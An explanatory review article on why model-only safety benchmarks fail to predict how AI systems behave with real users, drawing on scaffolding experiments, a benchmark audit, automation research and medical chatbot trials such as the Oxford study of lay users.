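# How User Understanding and Real-World Context Affect Whether an AI System Is Judged Safe

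## What is being judged when an AI system is called safe?

AI safety evaluation is the measurement of whether an AI system harms people or is likely to. Companies evaluate systems before release, governments and outside researchers run their own tests, and the results inform decisions about who may use a system and for what. Most of these evaluations are model-only tests, in which an evaluator gives a model fixed inputs and scores its outputs, but nobody uses the answers. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems and how design affects what they understand and do, look at what people type, how they read the reply and what they do next. A system can pass a model-only test and fail a test with users, partly because the two examine different things.

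Researchers use the word "safe" in different senses. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, use it broadly to mean the absence or successful mitigation of danger or harm, and note that AI researchers sometimes mean something narrower. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) reports that researchers have not even agreed on which topics belong to the field. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish two traditions. In "downstream" safety, engineers assess a machine in its context of use, which for a self-driving car means the road layout, speed limits and weather. In "upstream" safety, people who work on the most advanced AI models usually consider hazards that no single application creates, such as a model's ability to evade human control or to explain how to make a bomb. Model-only tests suit many upstream questions,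 but problems arise when someone uses an upstream result to settle a downstream question.

### Model, product and deployment

For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. The paper proposes that, for today's neural networks, a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction. It treats a model as an essential component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. By that reasoning, the European Commission regards a typical AI agent, a program that takes actions such as editing files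 or making purchases towards a goal a user has set, as a system.

A model's scaffolding is everything a company builds around it in a product, including the standing instructions, memory, search, tools and screen design. A deployment is the use of that product in a particular place, and the deployment context includes the users, the task, the setting, the surrounding workflow and any oversight. The European Commission gives the example of a bank using a CV-screening tool developed by another company. A third company may have supplied the tool's model. Suppose that recruiters at one bank read every application and treat the tool's ranking as a second opinion, while another bank automatically rejects everyone below a cut-off. An error in the ranking harms an applicant far more at the second bank, even though both banks use the same model and product.

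A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court faulted the system's developer rather than the underlying model because system-level components had elicited the obscene output.

### What a benchmark score means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Researchers usually give the model each task, then a program, a person or another language model marks each response against the rule, and the marks add up to a score. In TruthfulQA, for example, the tasks are questions that invite common falsehoods, and the score reflects how often the model avoids them. Because every model faces the same tasks under the same rule, a difference in score points to a difference between models. Models are harder to compare this way in a test where each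 user asks something different.

The score's meaning outside the test depends on construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. Rauh and colleagues describe a case in which reuse weakened validity. Researchers built the Winogender and WinoBias datasets to study bias in one narrow task, working out which person a pronoun refers to. Other researchers then used the same format as a general test of social bias in large generative systems. Of the 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity harms that Rauh and colleagues collected, 23% measured bias through associations between binary gender and occupation. A model could do well on all of those and still treat people badly because of their age, religion or disability.

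That problem is one of coverage, and more datasets could fix it. Datasets cannot show what happens once a person receives the output.

### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, provides a useful framework for evaluating safety beyond a system's output. It sorts evaluations into three layers, each covering more context than the one before.

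The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including outputs, training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers the people using the system. Evaluators at this layer study whether the system does its job for its actual users, whether it works better for some groups than others, and whether using it has side effects such as overreliance, which means following an AI when it is wrong. They also measure how well a person and a system perform together, as a study at Oxford did with members of the public and medical questions. Some effects at this layer may appear only after repeated use. The third layer, systemic impact, covers society, the economy and the natural environment. Effects too small to detect in any one conversation can become visible at this layer once millions of people use a system.

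Weidinger and colleagues apply all three levels of evaluation to misinformation. A capability test can show how often a system produces false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who reads them, the setting, and details such as whether the application clearly labels synthetic content, so evaluators have to study readers. Whether false beliefs then damage public knowledge depends on norms for sharing information and on institutions that check facts, so evaluators also need evidence from society at large. A high error rate in the capability test is a warning, but it doesn't establish that readers will be misled or that public knowledge will suffer.

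Evaluators can work on all the layers at once. The layers also overlap. When a tester tries to trick a system into harmful output, the result is evidence about capability, and the effort it took is evidence about interaction.

The framework draws on an argument from safety engineering. Industries that handled hazardous materials in tightly constrained processes used to assess how each component could fail, then treat the combined results as an assessment of the whole system. Weidinger and colleagues, following the engineer Nancy Leveson, argue that this method doesn't work where software and people interact freely, because accidents can arise from the interaction even when no component has failed.

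To see how often the outer two layers were evaluated, the group's co-authors and reviewers also gathered every safety evaluation of generative AI systems they knew of, up to 10 October 2023, and coded each by layer. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that 85.6% of the evaluations addressed capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact.

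These figures are now dated, and they count published evaluations, which is not a measure of effort or insight. A dataset is easy to publish, and one good user study may be worth twenty datasets. Still, a second, more systematic search found the same pattern. Rauh and colleagues searched academic databases, the websites of policy organisations and the technical documents that companies publish with their models, covering January 2018 to 15 December 2023. They identified more than 200 evaluations, most of which examined the model in isolation. Evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were more common for a few kinds of risk, such as socioeconomic harm and loss of personal autonomy. Because the two teams overlap heavily, the second search improves on the first count but does not independently confirm it.

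Rauh and colleagues attribute the imbalance to habit, since AI practitioners know and like automated benchmarks, and to company launch reports, which concentrated on capability. Access probably matters too, because anyone can send prompts to a commercial model, while its training data and filters stay private. The division of labour Weidinger and Isaac propose suggests a further reason. Model developers are best placed to test capability, whereas application developers and public authorities are better placed to test how particular features affect particular users. The company that publishes a new model's safety report is often not the one that uses the model with patients or job applicants.

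### Why testing the model cannot settle the matter

The three layers show where evidence is missing. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make a stronger claim, that no amount of evidence about the model alone could fill the gap. (Alignment, in their usage, is roughly whether a system behaves as its users need it to.) They write deployed behaviour as a function of three things:

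B = f(M, S, C)

Here M is the model's weights, which are its trained parameters. S is the scaffolding and C is the deployment context.

Their example is a pair of clinical tools that run on the same model. Deployment A passes each question straight to the model and returns the first response. Deployment B adds scaffolding that makes the model collect the patient's history, current medications and known allergies before it recommends anything. When a clinician asks each tool about a drug interaction, A answers the question as asked, while B points out the missing patient information and gives no recommendation until someone supplies it.

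With the two scaffolds written as S<sub>A</sub> and S<sub>B</sub>, the behaviours are f(M, S<sub>A</sub>, C) and f(M, S<sub>B</sub>, C), which differ. A test of the model depends only on M, which is the same in both, so it must return the same score for both. Any verdict based on that score applies equally to A and B. If one deployment is safe enough for the clinic and the other is not, the verdict is wrong about one of them, and a longer or harder test of M will not help. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, which means that the data fit more than one answer and more data of the same kind would not rule any of them out.

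However, M does identify B if S and C are fixed or make no difference. In practice every benchmark fixes them, since a model cannot run without some prompt, so the score describes the model under that prompt. Vishwarupe and colleagues want researchers to state these conditions. A paper would report that model M, under scaffold S in context C, scores X on certain dimensions, instead of claiming that "model M is aligned".

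The argument is valid but rather limited, because it proves only that a model's score *can* mislead about a deployment, not by how much. If scaffolding usually changed little, a benchmark would still be a good forecast. The clinical example also leaves out the user's situation. B's questions help a nurse who has the chart open, but a patient at home may not know what the last blood test showed, or may give up and look elsewhere.

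Vishwarupe and colleagues did try to measure the effect of S. They took three models and ran each under four sets of standing instructions: a plain prompt, one that told the model to clarify the request first, one that told it to propose a plan and wait for approval, and one that told it to state its confidence, its assumptions and ways to check the answer. Fifteen medical, legal and technical questions gave 60 transcripts per model, 180 in all. Two raters, who did not know which instructions lay behind which transcript, scored each from 0 to 2 on several properties. One was verification support, meaning help for the user in checking the answer. The mean scores for it, on the twelve questions that left out something important, were:

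| Model | Plain | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Support checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The instructions that raised Claude's score to the top of the scale had no measurable effect on GPT-4o's. Llama scored highest with the plain prompt, though the differences between its scores across prompts fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). A test using only the plain prompt would have predicted GPT-4o's other three averages exactly but would have been badly wrong about Claude's. Evaluators could not have known which model's score would hold across prompts without varying the scaffolding.

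Twelve transcripts per cell is a small sample, and standing instructions are the most minimal kind of scaffolding. No user took part, so the scores measure the help offered, not whether anyone used it. The results are also hard to reconcile with the paper's own rule that evidence from a lower level gives an "upper bound" for claims about a higher one. If the rule means that a deployed system can do no better than its model does in a plain test, Claude's rise from 0.42 to 2.00 contradicts it. Scaffolding can make a system perform better or worse than its benchmark score.

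In a sample conversation that was not part of the paper's blinded test, a user who takes the blood-pressure drug lisinopril asks whether a potassium supplement is safe. The plain prompt produces a warning that the combination can raise potassium too high and advice not to start without a doctor's explicit confirmation. The checking prompt produces an answer that adds a confidence level, the assumptions behind the advice, the normal range for a potassium test, and the circumstances in which the advice would be wrong. The plain answer is already cautious, but the longer one also gives the user a way to find out whether the advice applies to them.

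The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had reached a similar position in 2024 by considering deliberate misuse. *AI safety is not a model property*, their article in AI Snake Oil, argues that, with a few exceptions, a safety question has no meaning until someone specifies a context. Their example is a phishing email, which may be an ordinary note about a deadline with a link in it. The malicious part is the linked page, which the model never receives, so the model lacks the relevant context just as the tester does. They concede that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are wrong in any context. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures do belong in the model while others belong in the system or the deployment. B = f(M, S, C) is compatible with either view, since M is one of its three terms.

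### An audit of sixteen benchmarks

Do standard tests pick up any of these effects of scaffolding and context? Vishwarupe and colleagues examined eleven benchmarks and later added five, among them TruthfulQA, Chatbot Arena, HELM, MMLU-Pro and SafetyBench. They scored each one on eight properties of interaction, including whether the model clarifies vague requests, remembers what a user said earlier, lets the user steer how it works, and helps the user check the result. A benchmark earned 0 for a property it ignored, 1 for one it touched on incidentally and 2 for one it measured explicitly.

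Two trained coders from outside the author team separately scored every benchmark from its published documentation and had to support each score above zero with a quotation. They agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when coders agree perfectly, was 0.87. That is high, but on the original eleven benchmarks kappa was only 0.58 for the clarification property, where the coders struggled to tell incidental from deliberate measurement.

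None of the sixteen benchmarks measured whether users get help checking an answer. Fifteen scored zero on letting the user steer the process, and τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service-style tasks under a set of policies, scored 1. Several benchmarks measured some part of interaction, but mostly different parts, so their results do not together give an overall picture of any one system.

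Every benchmark scored 0 on checking, but one of those scores involved a judgement call. For HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests, one coder gave a 1 because its explanation metrics make reasoning more transparent. The other gave a 0 because those metrics serve researchers rather than users, and the final score was 0. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe their practice of choosing the lower score in doubtful cases as conservative. It does limit the credit benchmarks receive, but it also favours the paper's thesis, because every lowered score widens the gap they set out to show. The choice matters little for HELM, since even the coder who gave a 1 did not think it explicitly measured help for users.

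The team coded what sixteen benchmarks measure and ran no models, so the audit gives no evidence that models are bad at helping people check answers. Some may be good at it, but these benchmarks would not show it. The sample is also not a complete survey of safety tests. It includes MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, which test knowledge and reasoning, and few people would expect them to score a user's ability to verify anything.

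Using prompts from real users makes a benchmark's questions more realistic, but it doesn't involve those users in the scoring. WildBench draws its tasks from more than a million logged conversations between people and chatbots, yet it scores single responses against a checklist. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people talk to two models and vote for the better one, but its filtering loses the small credit Chatbot Arena had earned for clarification, memory and shared understanding.

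Vishwarupe and colleagues respond to the obvious defence of current practice, that only fixed tests scale and allow fair comparison between laboratories. They agree that comparison is valuable and propose to preserve it by standardising the scaffolding, so that every model is tested in the same few setups. That would deal with S but not with C, the people and the workplace.

### The operator who has to check

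Engineers met the same difficulty decades before chatbots. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) looked at industrial plants and flight decks where computers had taken over control and a human operator stayed on to monitor them. Designers often saw the operator as unreliable and tried to automate as much of the job as they could. The operator was left with the tasks designers had not worked out how to automate, plus the duty to step in when something went wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the more advanced the control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be.

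People also do the remaining job badly. Experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who takes over in an emergency is out of practice when the plant most needs an expert. And the company had installed the computer because it made better decisions than the operator, then asked the operator to judge whether those decisions were right. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Where a person must monitor the details, she proposed that the computer make decisions by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. She was describing verification support, though not by that name, and forty-three years later the audit found no benchmark that scored it.

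Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished the use, misuse and disuse of automation. *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. A standard example is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who trusted a faulty navigation system until the ship ran aground. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. When the danger is rare, even a sensitive alarm system produces mostly false alarms, and operators learn to ignore it. Current writers on AI usually say "overreliance" and "underreliance" instead of "misuse" and "disuse", which avoids confusion because "misuse" in AI safety now generally means using a system for a bad or forbidden purpose. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective article without new data,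 Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that overreliance on AI is a safety problem and not merely a flaw in interface design.

*Abuse*, the last of the four terms, occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. Parasuraman and Riley say that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. An evaluator who finds users accepting wrong answers therefore also has to find out who made them responsible for checking the answers and what means they had to do it.

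## Does a model that does well alone do well when people use it?

A model that does well alone does not necessarily do well when people use it, and in one large randomized trial the difference was wide. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues had members of the public judge the advice of a system that knew more than they did, a version of the job Bainbridge thought impossible for plant operators. Working alone, the models named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than people who used a search engine or their other usual sources.

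### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that might come up at home, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Each scenario described the patient's symptoms, life and medical history, and included unnecessary details so that participants had to work out what mattered. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, without knowing the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate, and the researchers merged these lists into an answer key.

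Between August and October 2024, the team recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers) or a control group, and balanced the groups to resemble the national population. People in the control group could use any source they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own, until every group had given 600 responses.

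Participants answered two questions: which health service they needed, and which medical conditions led them to choose it. The first answer had to match the doctors' choice exactly. The scoring of the second was generous, since one condition matching the answer key was enough, even if the participant misspelled it or also listed wrong ones. The team had registered the design and analysis of the human experiment in advance, which made it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. They added the model-only tests later to help explain the results.

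### Where the right answers went missing

For the model-only tests, the researchers gave each model the full text of a scenario and asked it the same two questions. They also used GPT-4o to extract every condition the models had mentioned to participants. Together, these show whether a model could answer correctly on its own and whether it mentioned the correct condition to participants.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
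|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions per final answer (95% confidence interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points between the model-only test and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's final answer. So more than half of the loss happened after a chatbot had made a correct suggestion. The models' ranking also changed from stage to stage. Llama 3 did best alone, Command R+ did best in conversation, and GPT-4o's users most often listed relevant conditions, although several of these differences are within the margin of error.

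Some of the second drop may come from the scoring. The chatbots mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and participants wrote down 1.33. One match was enough to score, so a shorter list was less likely to succeed. But participants were also poor at weeding out wrong suggestions. Of the conditions they listed, 38.7% were correct, compared with 34.0% of those the chatbots mentioned, so they did little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

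The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the chatbot users, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The chatbot users succeeded less than 34.5% of the time, which puts the control group's rate at less than about 48%, so both groups failed more often than they succeeded. The control group was also 1.57 times more likely to name one of the "red flag" conditions, the serious ones that a doctor would want to rule out.

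The gap between the models alone and their users was smaller for choosing a course of action, which is probably more important for safety, because someone who goes to the emergency department for the wrong reason still sees a doctor. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on average, and their users did so in fewer than 44.2%. The drop for Llama 3 was not statistically significant. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group, and people in all four groups tended to underestimate how serious their situation was.

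The models, as well as their users, made mistakes. Given the whole scenario, the models almost always named a relevant condition, but they chose the wrong level of care nearly half the time. A developer could have found this by testing the models alone. That test could not have shown that users would do no better with a chatbot than without one. On their project website, Bean and colleagues make a stronger claim, that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". The trial supports this for naming conditions, but it found no detectable difference in deciding where to seek care.

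### Inside the conversations

To see what had gone wrong, the researchers closely read 30 of the 1,800 conversations, one chosen at random for each combination of model and scenario. A sample this small can show types of failure but gives only a rough idea of how common each one is.

Many of the problems began with the first message. In 16 of the 30 conversations, the first message contained only part of the information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which might have pointed to gallstones. The participant could consult the written scenario, but a person without medical training may not know which details matter. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients for this reason.

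The chatbots also made mistakes. In two cases, they started with a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, they focused on a minor term in the user's message ("pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other). One chatbot gave a UK participant part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, recommended calling the Australian emergency line.

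In one alarming example, two users consulted GPT-4o about the scenario involving a bleed on the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (New York Times, 2026) printed parts of both conversations. GPT-4o told one user that it might be a migraine or tension headache and suggested resting in a dark, quiet room. It told the other to go to the emergency room. Bean and colleagues present the different answers as inconsistency because the messages were so alike. However, only the second user had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a recognised warning sign of a bleed. It is hard to say whose failure this was, because the first user left out an important fact and the model gave reassuring advice without asking how the headache began.

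The transcripts only partly explain why users did not adopt correct suggestions. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the chatbot could reply. Two seem to have judged the advice by how it was delivered, and one of them said the AI "seemed pretty confident". Another used a rather good strategy, holding back a symptom and later using it to check the chatbot's suggestions. Some users also got a good result after a bad start. In one conversation about the kidney-stone scenario, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but the user redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

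Users' opinions of the chatbots would not have exposed the problem. In a survey afterwards, people who had used GPT-4o were significantly more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, even though they had been worse at naming the condition and no better at choosing what to do.

### Exams and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether two other model-only tests could have predicted these results better. One was MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions in the answer key and compared each model's score on them with its users' results in the matching scenario. The exam score was higher than the users' success at naming conditions in all 30 pairings of model and scenario, and higher than their success at choosing a course of action in 26. In several pairings, the model scored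 above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

Exam scores were higher, as expected, but they were also largely uncorrelated with the human results. The lack of correlation is more damaging because it means a developer could not have used the exam scores to guess which scenarios would give people trouble. Small samples may explain some of it. Only six of the questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned bleeding on the brain. With six questions, one answer moves the score by about 17 points, and that much noise can hide a real relationship.

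The other candidate was a simulated user, a language model that plays the part of a person in a test. GPT-4o received each scenario with instructions to act as a patient without medical knowledge, consult one of the three chatbots and then answer the same two questions. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time. The simulation reproduced more than half of the fall from 94.9%, but the simulated patients still named a relevant condition far more often than real people did.

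Simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 pairings, all ten chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly, whereas real people given the same scenario varied. To check whether the simulation identified the harder scenarios, the researchers fitted a line to the simulated and human scores. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario ten points easier for simulated patients was also ten points easier for people. The slopes for choosing a course of action were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were −0.17 for Llama 3 and −0.01 for the other two models, which is no relationship. This was one simulator with one prompt, and others may do better.

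In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), Adam Mahdi, one of the study's senior authors, compared the testing he wants for such systems to clinical trials of new medicines. The comparison is imperfect because a drug stays the same after its trial, whereas developers had replaced all three models with stronger ones by the time the study was published, sixteen months after data collection ended.

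### Real symptoms and newer models

Participants were acting, and real patients might do better or worse. Real patients can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover and have more at stake than a £2.25 fee, but they may also be frightened or in too much pain to read carefully. The models tested are no longer the newest, so Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance, but they doubt that higher benchmark scores will automatically help real users.

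Part of the first difficulty, getting the facts out of the user, looks fixable. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,917 people who described their own symptoms to a chatbot in the Fitbit health app. The researchers, mostly at Google, used a single model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and randomly assigned each person to one of five sets of instructions for the model. One set let the user lead the conversation, as consumer chatbots generally do. The other four had the model ask for more information, using either the standard questions doctors learn for taking a medical history or questions of its own. The researchers then checked whether the model's five most likely diagnoses included the one the participant reported getting from a clinician.

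The right diagnosis was on the list in 77.5% of cases with the standard medical questions and 72.1% with the model's own questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. On average, the four interviewing versions were 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one. All the versions used the same model weights, so this is evidence from real users that scaffolding changes how a system performs.

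This result has several limitations. Only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses may have been mistaken or misreported. About 40,000 people enrolled, but only 13,917 completed a conversation. If long interviews drove away impatient users, the people who remained would make interviewing look better than it is. The model also outperformed clinicians who read the same transcripts, but those clinicians could not ask their own questions. Most importantly, Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the model's list, not whether participants understood it or made a better decision because of it. Most of the loss in the Oxford trial occurred at that stage.

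A model's questions don't help if the user ignores them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) developed a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that asks for missing details. In one early round, one of ten participants directly answered its questions. Some hadn't noticed them among the long paragraphs of advice, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". A test of the model alone would have credited the system for asking, without showing whether users answered.

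The designers then moved the advice into a separate column, leaving only the questions in the main conversation. They had 130 people try both this version and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash on their own health questions. In the conversations that participants shared, the ordinary model's first reply contained no question 90.1% of the time, while the redesigned version's contained a specific question 87.7% of the time, and users answered far more often than with the earlier design. Participants rated the redesigned version as more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which to use in future. Sayres and colleagues measured satisfaction, not whether people made correct decisions, and the results for GPT-4o users in the Oxford trial show that the two don't always go together.

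### Tests that start too late

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, argue that most medical tests of language models skip the hardest part of a consultation, because someone has already turned the patient's vague complaint into a clear case before the model sees it. They call the difference between the complaint and the case the preformulation gap. Doctors close this gap by taking a history, which gives them much of what they need for a diagnosis. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66 cases.

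The argument partly applies to the Oxford trial too. Its participants chose what to type, but they worked from an account in which doctors had already written down every relevant symptom. A real patient has to notice the symptoms first, so the trial may have been easier than real use in this respect.

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested three current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases that open with a brief and usually harmless-sounding message. In one, the patient is vomiting and suspects food poisoning. Later messages show that the patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, which suggests ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each model went through each case once, making 12 conversations. In nine of them, the first reply included home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the models began the vomiting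 case by asking about long-term illness or regular medication.

All three recognised the danger and recommended more urgent care once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin. They had the medical knowledge but had not asked about missed insulin. They were more careful when the opening message sounded alarming. For example, when a patient reported chest pain, all three began with emergency warning signs and asked questions.

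The researchers then repeated the test with a short instruction that told the models to ask the most important questions first, correct any unsafe plans, recommend a suitable level of care and write a summary the patient could read to a clinician. The number of conversations in which the first reply advised home care fell from nine to none. But the script revealed the important facts at set points, whatever the model asked, so the researchers ran the vomiting case again with a simulated patient who gave medical information only in response to questions, until a scripted remark about the skipped insulin. Without the instruction, the diabetes came to light before that remark in one of three conversations. With it, the models asked questions before giving advice, but in all three conversations they missed the one that would have revealed the diabetes.

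These numbers are tiny, and the researchers describe the work as a demonstration. They scored the transcripts themselves, included no harmless cases to test for excessive caution, and did not compare the models with human clinicians. They also note that the models' final recommendations were usually cautious with or without the instruction, and that some early advice can be reasonable. The study does show that a mid-2026 model can still begin by accepting the patient's mistaken explanation. It had no human participants, so it does not show whether people now follow good advice when they get it.

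### Has the gap narrowed?

People with medical training have benefited from language models. In the randomized trial reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model got 77.5% of their top diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for students without one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 doctors raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. Medical training probably helps users enter the right facts and judge the reply, but these studies also used different models and tasks from the Oxford trial. Even doctors can fail to use good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but doctors using AI did not clearly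 outperform the AI alone.

The question remains open for the general public, because no published trial appears to have repeated the Oxford design with 2026 models and scored people's final decisions. The nearest counterpart is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial with 6,360 adults. Each participant read one of 48 short scenarios, gave a diagnosis and a level of care unaided, and then answered again after using either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models, v3 or r1. Because everyone answered twice, the trial could measure how much the tool changed each person's answers and whether it made them better or worse, which the Oxford trial could not do. The trial also tested four models working alone and 33 general physicians on the same scenarios.

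The trial registry lists the study as completed but gives no results. When they appear, one exclusion rule will need a close look. The team dropped anyone who finished in under 180 seconds in the search group, or under 360 seconds in the chatbot group. A higher limit for the chatbot group is reasonable because a conversation takes longer than a search. But if it also removed more of the careless participants from that group than from the search group, the comparison would be biased in the chatbot's favor.

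## How do people decide whether to follow an AI, and how is that measured?

A person who gets an answer from a chatbot has to judge how likely it is to be right, often from the wording alone, and then decide what to do with it. Participants in the Oxford trial were bad at this. Other researchers have studied the judgement and the decision separately, using simpler tasks where every answer is clearly right or wrong.

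### What users think the model knows

Calibration is the match between how confident someone is in an answer and how often such answers are right. Someone who gives each of a hundred answers a 70% chance of being right is well calibrated if about 70 of them are. A language model also has a kind of confidence, because it assigns probabilities to the possible answers before it produces one, but users don't normally see those numbers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the difference between users' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence, which they call the calibration gap.

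The team tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia questions. For the multiple-choice questions, they took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the four options. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Across two experiments, 301 people in the United States each read 40 questions with the model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

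The main measure was expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average those differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (n<sub>m</sub> / N) × |confidence<sub>m</sub> − accuracy<sub>m</sub>|

Here n<sub>m</sub> is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. A score of zero is perfect, but a user who gives every answer a 55% chance of being right, when 55% of them are, scores zero without knowing anything about any particular answer. So the team also measured discrimination using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

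| | Model's own confidence | Users, default explanations | Users, wording matched to model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5: AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2: ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2: AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o: ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o: AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Users who read the models' default explanations were only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities separated the two much better, so the models had useful information that their explanations did not convey. Users' calibration error was far larger than the model's for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, mostly because users were overconfident, but only slightly larger for GPT-4o.

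The choice of questions probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The researchers included many more hard questions than a random sample would contain, to cover the whole range of model confidence. GPT-4o was right on 85% of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of those the participants saw, so someone who expected its usual accuracy would look overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain the difference in AUC, though, because the model's AUC comes from the same questions.

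In the second experiment, the team had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Users were more confident in an answer when the model expressed more certainty and when the explanation was longer. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones 34. The longer explanations did not make users better at spotting wrong answers. Average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was.

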